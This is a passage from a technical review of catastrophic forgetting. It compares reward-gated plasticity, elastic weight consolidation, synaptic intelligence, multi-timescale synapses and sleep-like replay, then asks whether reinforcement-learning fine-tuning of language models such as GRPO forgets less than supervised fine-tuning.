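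The controller that Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, designed receives no reward. It takes in the current input and information about each neuron, including a running summary of its activity, and then sets four numbers for every neuron. Two of them determine the weights that the neuron uses:

$$w_i = \alpha_i\,\theta_i + \gamma_i\,\bar{\theta}_i$$

where $\theta_i$ are weights that gradient descent trains in the usual way, and $\bar{\theta}_i$ is a slowly moving average of them that serves as a longer-term memory. The other two numbers adjust the neuron's response to its input. The controller itself also learns by gradient descent, from the same labelled examples as the rest of the network.

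The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is partly a plasticity gate. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta_i$ is $\alpha_i$ times the gradient for $w_i$, so with plain gradient descent, a coefficient near zero both reduces the influence of the neuron's current weights and slows its learning.

The main experiments measured how quickly a network relearned old tasks. After training it on a long sequence of tasks, the experimenters let it practise each earlier task briefly, then compared its accuracy with that of a newly initialised network given the same practice. When the tasks were to memorise random labels for small photographs, the experienced network was 13.8 percentage points ahead. It was also 8.1 points ahead on tasks it had never seen, which suggests that much of its advantage on old tasks did not come from remembering them. With random labels for handwritten digits, it was 7.2 points ahead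 on old tasks and 7.0 on new ones.

A network cannot remember labels it has never seen, so much of its advantage on old tasks probably reflects a general improvement in learning. The comparison is imperfect because the network relearned old tasks after the whole sequence but was given new ones at every stage.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues tested retention only with replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into training on new ones. The store held 4,000 examples. The table shows final accuracy on earlier tasks, then average accuracy on each task while the network was learning it.

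| Test | Old tasks, replay alone | Old tasks, replay with NeuMoSync | During learning, replay alone | During learning, replay with NeuMoSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 63.0% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 61.6% | 66.5% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 7.4% | 18.9% | 75.8% | 94.4% |
| Photographs, Tiny ImageNet | 32.2% | 41.0% | 90.2% | 91.3% |

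NeuMoSync improved the final accuracy on old tasks in all four tests. In the test with 100 categories, part of the gain came from learning more initially. The share retained, roughly measured as final accuracy divided by accuracy during learning, also rose from 10 to 20 per cent. On the scrambled digits, that share fell slightly, from 88 to 85 per cent.

The controller therefore seems to help replay preserve old skills in most of these tests, although 20 per cent is still severe forgetting. No run used the controller without stored examples, so we cannot tell how much it would preserve alone. A method called HAT, which does receive the identity of each task, ended with higher accuracy on old tasks in the last two tests, at 25.0 and 51.6 per cent.

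### A learned gate and two retested tasks

Levine and colleagues tested retention more directly in AutoHebb, their network whose controller combines its own activity with feedback about right and wrong answers. The network learned two tasks in turn, with no cue for which one was current. One was the ranking task described earlier. In the other, the network learned whether some pairs of items belonged to the same group and had to infer the rest (if A goes with B and B goes with C, then A goes with C). After the network had learned the second task, they tested it on both, using pairs it had not practised.

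The best version of AutoHebb had two control signals instead of one. Its accuracy hardly depended on which task came first:

| Task | Accuracy when learned first | Accuracy when learned second |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Grouping | 77.7% | 77.2% |

Chance is 50 per cent. The scores in the left column are not clearly lower than those in the right, as they would be if learning the second task had overwritten the first. Separate versions of AutoHebb that had to learn only one task scored 98.6 per cent on ranking and 93.3 per cent on grouping. Handling both tasks thus seems to reduce accuracy, but no more on the old task than on the recent one.

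Most of the comparison methods failed to learn both tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much the gate contributed. The better of two Hebbian networks without a gate scored 72 per cent on ranking when it learned that task first, but stayed close to chance on grouping whichever task it learned first. Elastic weight consolidation scored at chance on both tasks.

AutoHebb also had the advantage of preparation that some competitors, including elastic weight consolidation, lacked. Before the test, gradient descent had tuned AutoHebb's fixed weights on sequences of two to four tasks of the same kinds, with new items each time. The version with a single control signal had the same preparation but averaged only between 55 and 70 per cent, and its results varied widely over three runs.

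To test a case where there was nothing left to learn, Levine and colleagues repeatedly showed an AutoHebb network the same pair of items from the ranking. This procedure can badly disrupt older learning models' performance on the other pairs. AutoHebb still performed well afterwards, while two other networks did not. Its control signal weakened as the repetitions continued, although the network's earlier training had not involved such repetition.

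This is the closest any of these systems comes to a learned gate that closes at mastery. It is good evidence that the gate reduces needless weight change, but it does not show that the weaker signal protected the other pairs, because the experimenters did not test whether that knowledge was lost when the signal stayed at its original strength.

In a longer test, networks learned a random sequence of ten ranking and grouping tasks, and Levine and colleagues tracked average accuracy on all tasks so far. AutoHebb performed best overall, but its accuracy declined faster than that of two weaker networks as the tasks accumulated. Because the average includes both old and recent tasks, the decline could come from forgetting, poorer learning of later tasks, or both.

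## Why can a new task still overwrite an old one under a reward gate?

A reward gate can close once a network has mastered a task, but it has to open again for the network to learn the next one. The first rewards on a new task differ from the critic's predictions, so the success signal grows and the weights start to change. If the old skill depends on some of the same weights, the network can lose it through ordinary interference.

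A global gate multiplies every weight change by the same number $m$. For a small step of gradient descent on a new task B, the change in the loss on the old task A is then

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,m\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

A positive $m$ scales the step without changing its direction, so the gate controls when the network learns but not which weights are spared. In the earlier two-weight network, training on B moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and halved the output on A. A gate that halves every step only makes this take about twice as long. If the gate closes when B's output is within 0.1 of its target, the weights stop at (0.1, 0.5), and A's output is 0.6 instead of 1. Closing the gate sooner would preserve more of A but leave B less well learned.

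Leimer, Herzog and Senn (2019), in *Synaptic weight decay with selective consolidation enables fast learning without catastrophic forgetting*, simulated a network whose success signal was the reward minus its running average. In a first context, the network learned to tell two noisy patterns apart over 200 presentations. After a break, it learned two other patterns that overlapped strongly with the first two but required different responses. Its performance on the first pair then fell to about a third of the original level. The learning rule also has a term that acts regardless of reward, which may have contributed to the loss. But the loss was greater when the contexts overlapped more, as one would expect from interference.

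Agents that play Atari games have the same problem. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained deep Q-networks on ten games in turn. These networks learn from a temporal-difference prediction error. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, for human-level play. Without protection against forgetting, the total stayed below 1, because the agents never learned to play more than one game at a time.

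### Restricting change to some of the connections

Letting each task change only some of the connections had, to a first approximation, no effect on retention in the linear network described earlier. Hiratani analysed this by making a different random subset of inputs plastic for each task, and the result held however small the subset was.

The reason is that the plastic weights have to change more to make up for the fixed ones. Suppose task B requires the output to change by $\delta$, and only the weights from a set of inputs $P$ can change. In the simplest case of one input pattern per task, learning B changes the output on A by

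$$\Delta \hat{y}_A = \delta\,\frac{\sum_{i\in P} x^A_i\,x^B_i}{\sum_{i\in P} (x^B_i)^2}$$

If $P$ is a random half of a large number of inputs, both sums are about half as large, so their ratio stays about the same. Suppose both tasks activate the same 1,000 inputs at a strength of 1, and B needs the output to be lower by 1. Each plastic weight falls by 0.001 if all the weights are plastic, or by 0.002 if only 500 are. A's output drops by 1 in both cases because A's signals pass through the changed weights.

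Silencing the inputs themselves does help. If each task uses its own random half of the inputs, only half of the inputs active for B are also active for A, so learning B disturbs A less. When each task uses a random fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs, the earlier formula for retention still holds with $\alpha\rho_a$ in place of the input similarity $\rho_a$. In the worst case, with identical inputs and unrelated outputs, retention rises from −1 to 0.69 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. However, the tasks also share less useful knowledge. Averaged over all degrees of similarity, silencing a quarter of the inputs raises retention from 0.72 to 0.85 and the benefit of the first task for learning the second from 0.17 to 0.19. Silencing many more inputs raises retention further but reduces that benefit.

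The result for plasticity assumes that the network is linear, the two tasks are random, and the inputs greatly outnumber the independent features that generate them. It also assumes that the network trains until it has fully learned each task. Hiratani does not rule out benefits from restricting plasticity under other conditions. Velez and Clune's regional modulation worked well, but their network had a separate output for each season, so winter learning could take place in connections that the summer response didn't use.

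### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation protects weights according to how much the old task depends on them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew inspiration from animals, citing experiments in which some of a mouse's synapses grew when it learned a skill and stayed enlarged after it learned other tasks. When researchers selectively erased these enlargements, the mouse lost the skill.

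After the network learns task A, the method records its weights $\theta^*_A$ and estimates the importance $F_i$ of each one. While learning task B, the network minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs for the more important weights. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which for a single weight is the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer. Near a minimum it approximates the curvature in the earlier formula for damage to an old task.

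In the two-weight network, this method misses the weights (0, 1), which would solve both tasks. Both weights contribute equally to A, so each has an importance of 1. With $\lambda$ at 1, training on B ends at a compromise, (0.25, 0.5), where the output on A is 0.75 instead of 1 and the output on B is 0.25 instead of 0.

The full Fisher information is a matrix that also records how weights can compensate for each other. In this example it would penalise only changes in the sum of the two weights, so $w_2$ could rise as $w_1$ fell, and training would reach (0, 1) for any positive $\lambda$. Hiratani likewise found in the linear analysis that the full matrix gave nearly perfect retention unless the two tasks had virtually identical input features. The usual version, which keeps one number per weight, was much more sensitive to task similarity and to the strength of the penalty. But for a network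 with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries. The simpler version did much better in a nonlinear network that classified digits, possibly because few of its hidden neurons were active at once.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Ordinary training overwrote the old tasks. A penalty that treated all weights equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest increase in errors.

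The Atari agents also learned several games with this method. They had additional help, including a module that recognised the current game, a separate store of recent experience for each recognised game, and a few game-specific parameters. The penalty applied only to games with at least 20 million frames of play. Telling the agents which game was running improved the results only slightly, so this setup could largely detect the task changes it depended on.

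Learning a task well can weaken its protection. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that the importance estimate shrinks as the network becomes more confident. For the weights into the output for the correct category, a common version of the estimate is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that category. This factor is 0.01 when $p$ is 90 per cent and 0.0001 when $p$ is 99 per cent. Continued practice with the cross-entropy loss keeps raising $p$, which further reduces the protection.

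The low estimate is partly correct, because the loss is almost flat around the final weights. But a new task may move the weights well beyond this flat region. The exact Fisher information averages over the network's own predicted answers, which gives a factor of $p(1-p)$. That factor also shrinks, but only from 0.09 to about 0.01. Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of the network's scores for each category when calculating importance, so that a confident correct answer gives a large value. They report that this clearly outperformed the original method and several variants.

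Synaptic intelligence estimates importance during learning instead of at the end. In Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, each weight keeps a running total of how much its changes have reduced the loss:

$$\omega_k = -\int g_k\,\dot{\theta}_k\,dt, \qquad \Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

Here $g_k$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, $\Delta_k$ is the total distance the weight moved during the task, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The importance $\Omega_k$, summed over past tasks, replaces $F_i$ in a penalty of the same form.

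When the two-weight network learns A from zero, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Each weight accounts for 0.25 of this drop and moves by 0.5, so its importance is 0.25/0.5², or 1. This value agrees with the Fisher estimate, but it is accumulated over the whole path, so it does not vanish when the error reaches zero. The method still assigns one number to each weight, so it leads to the same kind of compromise between A and B.

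In one test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. By the end, average accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance without the penalty but only slightly with it. On ten tasks with scrambled pixels, the method performed about as well as elastic weight consolidation and slightly worse than a network that trained on all the tasks together.

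### Connections that change at several speeds

Both penalties require a signal that a task has ended, so that the program can fix the importance values. A connection that keeps its own record of the past can do without this signal. Zenke and Laborieux (2024) argue in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* that continual learning requires synapses with an internal state that changes over several timescales, and a plasticity rule that uses this state to regulate each synapse separately.

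Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested an existing model of this kind in agents that learn from reward. Each weight is the first in a chain of variables $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that influence their neighbours:

$$\dot{u}_k = \frac{b_{k-1}\,(u_{k-1}-u_k) - b_k\,(u_k-u_{k+1})}{a_k}$$

They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The variable $u_k$ is the level of liquid in a beaker, $a_k$ is the area of its base, and $b_k$ is the width of the tube to the next beaker. Learning adds liquid to the first beaker or removes it, and the level there is the weight. Each beaker has twice the base area of the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so the level responds about four times more slowly with each step down the chain. A brief change to the weight hardly affects the levels far down the chain, which later pull the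 weight back towards its earlier value, but a lasting change gradually shifts those levels too.

In the main test, agents alternated between balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit, switching every 20,000 rounds. Ordinary agents learned to balance the pole at first, but after training on the fruit task they often could not learn it again. The agent with complex synapses relearned it quickly every time. The test measured how fast the agents recovered after each switch, so it does not show how well they would have performed without further practice. Consolidation did not depend on knowing when the task changed, but the network used separate scaling factors and biases for each task.

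A second test used a single task, balancing a pole, with no replay of past experience. Ordinary agents could not maintain good performance at any of the learning rates tested, whereas agents with complex synapses did so perfectly in most runs. The proposed explanation is that an agent that keeps the pole upright rarely encounters a badly tilted one, so continued training can erase its knowledge of how to recover, much as the agents described earlier forgot a danger they had learned to avoid. Multi-timescale synapses therefore seem to help against both interference and damage from continued practice.

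In a simpler test with a table of values instead of a network, Kaplanis and colleagues let the eligibility trace control the flow into the deeper variables. This version stopped further consolidation of values that the agent had not used recently, and it was the quickest to find a reward that had moved. They suggest that a dopamine-like signal could also control the flow. Reward would then influence how long a weight change lasts, as well as whether it happens. However, in early experiments with larger networks on Atari games, agents with complex synapses struggled to match ordinary ones.

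Leimer and colleagues use only two parts per weight. Their model draws on the biological hypothesis of tagging and capture, in which recent activity marks a synapse with a temporary change, and the change lasts only if the synapse then captures certain proteins. The fast part $w^f$ learns from the reward signal and decays at a rate $\lambda_w$, over about 42 simulated minutes. The slow part $w^s$ changes according to

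$$\Delta w^s = \lambda_w\,w^f\;\Theta(|w^f|-\theta_w)\;\Theta(\bar{V}-\theta_V)$$

where $\Theta$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. What the fast part loses through decay moves into the slow part if two conditions hold: the fast part exceeds a threshold $\theta_w$, and the average voltage of the receiving neuron, $\bar{V}$, exceeds a threshold $\theta_V$. Otherwise it disappears. Soltoggio's Hypothesis Testing Plasticity also makes only strong changes permanent, but it has no condition on voltage.

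With this rule, the network kept what it had learned in the first context even when the contexts overlapped as much as possible, as long as the two patterns within each context were different enough. Performance improved after a break because small random changes in the fast part faded, so the rule reduces drift as well as interference. It does not need a signal when the context changes, but the fast part must last long enough for learning and then fade before it disrupts the next context. Mixing easy and difficult tasks can also trigger consolidation too early and hamper learning.

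### Replay and sleep

Replay usually requires storing old examples to mix into new training. In *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026), for example, the program keeps 500 examples from each earlier task and adds 32 stored examples to every training step. The stored data grows with the number of tasks, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it.

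Networks can also reactivate old skills without stored examples. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal that forages for small bars in a grid. Task 1 rewarded the animal for eating horizontal bars and punished it for eating bars along one diagonal. Task 2 rewarded it for eating vertical bars and punished it for eating those along the other diagonal. The score was the share of eaten bars that were rewarding, so chance was 0.5.

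The network had 842 spiking neurons, and reward-modulated STDP changed the connections to its output neurons. The success signal was 1 for a rewarding bar, −0.001 for a punishing one and −0.0001 for an empty square. The rule did not subtract the expected reward, so the experiment did not test a gate that closes once a task is mastered.

During simulated sleep, the network received no sensory input, and random spikes activated its hidden neurons. Ordinary STDP replaced reward-modulated learning. Periods of sleep alternated with equally short periods of training on Task 2.

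| Training after Task 1 | Score on Task 1 | Score on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Task 2 alone | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Task 2 alternating with Task 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 2 alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Golden and colleagues explain that each short period of Task 2 slightly damages the connections for Task 1. During sleep, random activity favours the strongest connections, and STDP strengthens them again. Plasticity without a success signal repaired an old skill here, although it causes drift in other networks. The repair had to come early, because sleep alone could not recover Task 1 after one long session of Task 2. If the network then practised Task 1 again, with periods of sleep in between, it relearned Task 1 and kept Task 2.

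The random spikes did not have to carry information about the old task. In the main experiment, each hidden neuron fired at about the average rate it had shown during earlier training, but giving all of them the same rate worked almost as well, with scores of 0.67 and 0.69. Freezing the strongest connections from Task 1 did not produce the same result. Freezing 1 per cent left Task 1 at 0.54, freezing 5 per cent gave 0.65 and 0.61, and freezing 10 per cent preserved Task 1 but kept Task 2 at chance.

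These results come from a favourable setup with only two tasks. The hidden layer had learned to recognise all four kinds of bar before training on either task, and its incoming connections then stayed fixed. Sleep therefore protected only the final layer of connections.

### How the methods compare

The table lists what each method requires in the versions described here. The drift entries for the two penalty methods and for replay are inferred from how those methods work.

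| Method | Signal when tasks change | Stored data | Extra numbers per weight | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Needed, but the network can infer it | None for the penalty | 2 | Interference, and drift in weights already protected |
| Synaptic intelligence | Needed | None | 3 | Interference, and drift in weights already protected |
| Multi-timescale synapses | Not needed for consolidation | None for consolidation | 2 to 29 | Both |
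| Early decay with selective consolidation | Not needed | None | 1 | Both |
| Sleep-like reactivation | Not needed, but sleep must alternate with training | Average firing rates | 0 | Interference |
| Replay | Depends on how examples are chosen | Examples of old tasks | 0 | Both |

Recent studies confirm that elastic weight consolidation works on simple benchmarks. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments with scrambled pixels and added a version with rotated images. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks slightly harder to learn.

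Restricting changes to important weights works less well on harder problems. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it was not effective for networks that learn to reproduce how a system changes over time. Stronger penalties made later tasks harder to learn, and no penalty strength gave a usable result on the main overall measure. A review, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that restricting these weights also makes it harder for new learning to improve performance on old tasks.

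Liu and Chang say that methods that store old examples generally perform better than those that don't, but they consider direct comparisons misleading because storage isn't always allowed. Researchers also combine the two approaches. The nuclear monitoring study tests elastic weight consolidation together with replay, and *Forget Less, Retain More* (2025) tests elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence as additions to replay.

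## Does reward-based training of language models forget less?

Language models usually forget less when they learn from reward than when they learn from example answers, but much of the reported difference depends on how gently the experimenters trained them. In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. The reward signal can stop the model from learning on questions it always answers correctly, but this seems to explain little of the difference in forgetting.

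### The advantage as a plasticity gate

A language model with weights $\theta$ gives every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for these models, sample an answer and then change the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely, and the advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline. The weight update has the form of a three-factor rule, with the advantage as the success signal and the gradient as the eligibility trace. For a single neuron that fires with probability $\rho$, a logistic function of its summed input, the gradient for a weight with input $x$ is $(Y-\rho)\,x$, which is the eligibility trace in R-max. In a large network, computing the gradient requires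 information from many layers, which a single synapse would not have.

As in R-max, the trace averages zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

This holds only if the model itself generates the answers. Suppose a model always answers 5 + 7 correctly, writing "12" 80 per cent of the time and "twelve" 20 per cent of the time, and both answers earn a reward of 1. The model computes a score for each answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the score of "twelve" is 0.8 when the model samples "twelve" and −0.2 when it samples "12". With raw reward as the signal, the average change in that score is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so there is no unsupervised bias.

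Supervised fine-tuning has no such balance. If the example answer is always "twelve", the first update raises its score by 0.8 times the learning rate, and later updates push it further up. The weights change to favor one spelling, although every answer was already correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that fitting such a preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, so training on correct examples can still cause forgetting.

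### A group of eight

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each prompt therefore has its own expected reward, as each pattern did with the stimulus-specific critic. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation.

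If all eight answers in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero. Other gates based on prediction error behave the same way.

With seven correct answers out of eight, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125}$, or 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of 0.125/0.33, about +0.38, and the failure gets −0.875/0.33, about −2.65. These values use the standard deviation in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), which divides by eight. Dividing by seven would give advantages of +0.35 and −2.47.

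The gate therefore does not close smoothly. When four of eight answers are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a lone failure has a much larger effect than a failure halfway through learning. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage exactly 1 in any group with mixed results. Such groups become rarer as the model improves, but the signal within them does not weaken. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, 57 per cent of groups of eight are mixed. At 99 per cent, about 8 per cent are.

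Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences in reward. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) based 90 per cent of the reward on a correct answer and 10 per cent on the required format. If all eight answers are correct but one has the wrong format, the rewards are seven 1s and one 0.9. The advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if that answer had been wrong.

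Other terms can move the weights even when every advantage is zero. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, this penalty is the only part of the GRPO objective that still has an effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this with 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, so it may help preserve old skills.

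Some designers add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more answers. In the example, it would push "12" and "twelve" towards equal probability but also make wrong answers more likely. The optimiser may also change the weights through weight decay or momentum left over from earlier updates. Other prompts in the same batch may still produce advantages, and so change the same weights.

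When all the rewards in a group are identical, the gate closes and the model gets no learning signal, which engineers often regard as wasted computation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes how DAPO replaces such groups, while RL-ZVP gives them non-zero advantages based on the model's uncertainty. RL-ZVP therefore deliberately keeps changing the weights after the model has mastered a task.

### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

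In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. GRPO rewarded only success and did not penalize divergence from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods' best trade-offs between learning new skills and keeping old ones.

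The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised models lost old skills as they gained new ones, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. The comparison covered many settings and matched the models on new-task performance, so one badly tuned run cannot explain the result. It may still have left out the gentlest supervised settings.

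In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older policy-gradient method, which they ran with raw reward instead of an advantage.

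| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
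| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a sequence of seven tasks that combine pictures and text. After supervised fine-tuning on the whole sequence, scores were an average of 10.4 points below their best values, and accuracy on the first task, ScienceQA, had fallen from 95.2 to 76.1 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the score on MMMU, a general test that was not part of the training, from 52.1 to 40.1 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2. But the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which makes it hard to attribute the result to reward alone. Equal rates would not guarantee a fair comparison either, because the two methods use different updates.

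### Four possible explanations

If the closing gate protected old skills, a method whose gate stays open would forget more. Shenfeld and colleagues tested such a method, 1–0 Reinforce, on the chemistry task. Its success signal is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, so the signal is at its maximum when the model has mastered a prompt. The method preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. On arithmetic, REINFORCE also left Qwen's other skills unharmed, and it gained slightly more than supervised fine-tuning. Several of the other REINFORCE results are weaker evidence, because those models learned much less than the GRPO models and so had less opportunity to forget.

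A gate that closes once the task is mastered may still reduce diffusion when training continues long afterward. None of these comparisons tests that case separately, because most of the forgetting they measure happens while the model is still learning the new task, when the gate is open under every method.

Training on the model's own answers explains the results better. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differ in whether the answers come from the model and whether training pushes it away from wrong answers. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which use the model's own answers, caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which use answers from elsewhere, caused more. This was true even though SimPO, like GRPO, pushes the model away from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues instead attribute the reduced forgetting to reinforcement learning concentrating its updates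 on questions within the model's ability. That may contribute, but it does not explain why forgetting differs so much between 1–0 Reinforce and supervised fine-tuning, which both learn only from correct answers.

The answers also need to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues had a model answer all the prompts once before training, then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. It still forgot a good deal. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. When Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as under ordinary supervised training.

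Shenfeld and colleagues argue that learning from its own answers protects a model because it keeps the model's behaviour close to where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. It is zero if the two give every answer the same probability. They average it over prompts from the new task, so measuring it requires no data from old tasks.

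For example, suppose the starting model writes "12" with probability 0.4, "twelve" with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the other two gives a model that writes "12" with probability 0.8 and "twelve" with probability 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all models that always answer correctly, this one has the smallest divergence from the starting model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which here is log 2, or 0.69. If supervised training instead produces a model that writes "twelve" every time, the divergence is log 10, or 2.30.

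They also prove that an idealised policy-gradient method ends at the closest solution it can represent, though ordinary updates may only come near that solution. If the model has a separate score for each answer, small gradient steps favour "12" somewhat more than the closest solution does, because the model samples "12" more often. The divergence would then be between 0.69 and 0.92, still far below 2.30.

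Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment to separate the effect of distance from that of the training method. They pretrained a network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, so the task had many solutions. Divergence from the starting network predicted forgetting of the clothing task under both supervised and reinforcement learning, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58.

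They then calculated the labels that would solve the digit task with the least divergence and trained a network on them with supervised learning. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, a network trained on the answers of a reward-trained network retained old skills as well as the reward-trained one did. Training on its own sampled answers can therefore keep a model close to its starting point, but suitable examples from elsewhere can work too.

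The evidence that distance predicts forgetting is weaker in large models. Shenfeld and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.71 in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, and in some pairs of runs the one with the higher divergence forgot less. In Llama 3.2 1B, one supervised method had a divergence of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while another had a divergence of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though with only six runs per comparison. Divergence on the new task probably captures part of what matters but misses changes that appear only on prompts from old tasks.

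The last explanation is that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this apparent sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are at least 0.004 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.001. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared but the models performed identically. Sparse updates are therefore unlikely to explain why old skills survived. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B than supervised training did. However, the model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, so part of the preservation may come from learning less.

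### Gentler supervised training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the main challenge to these comparisons in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated part of Chen and colleagues' study, first with settings based on the original training program and then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the change in the other skills, both in percentage points.

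| Model and trained task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
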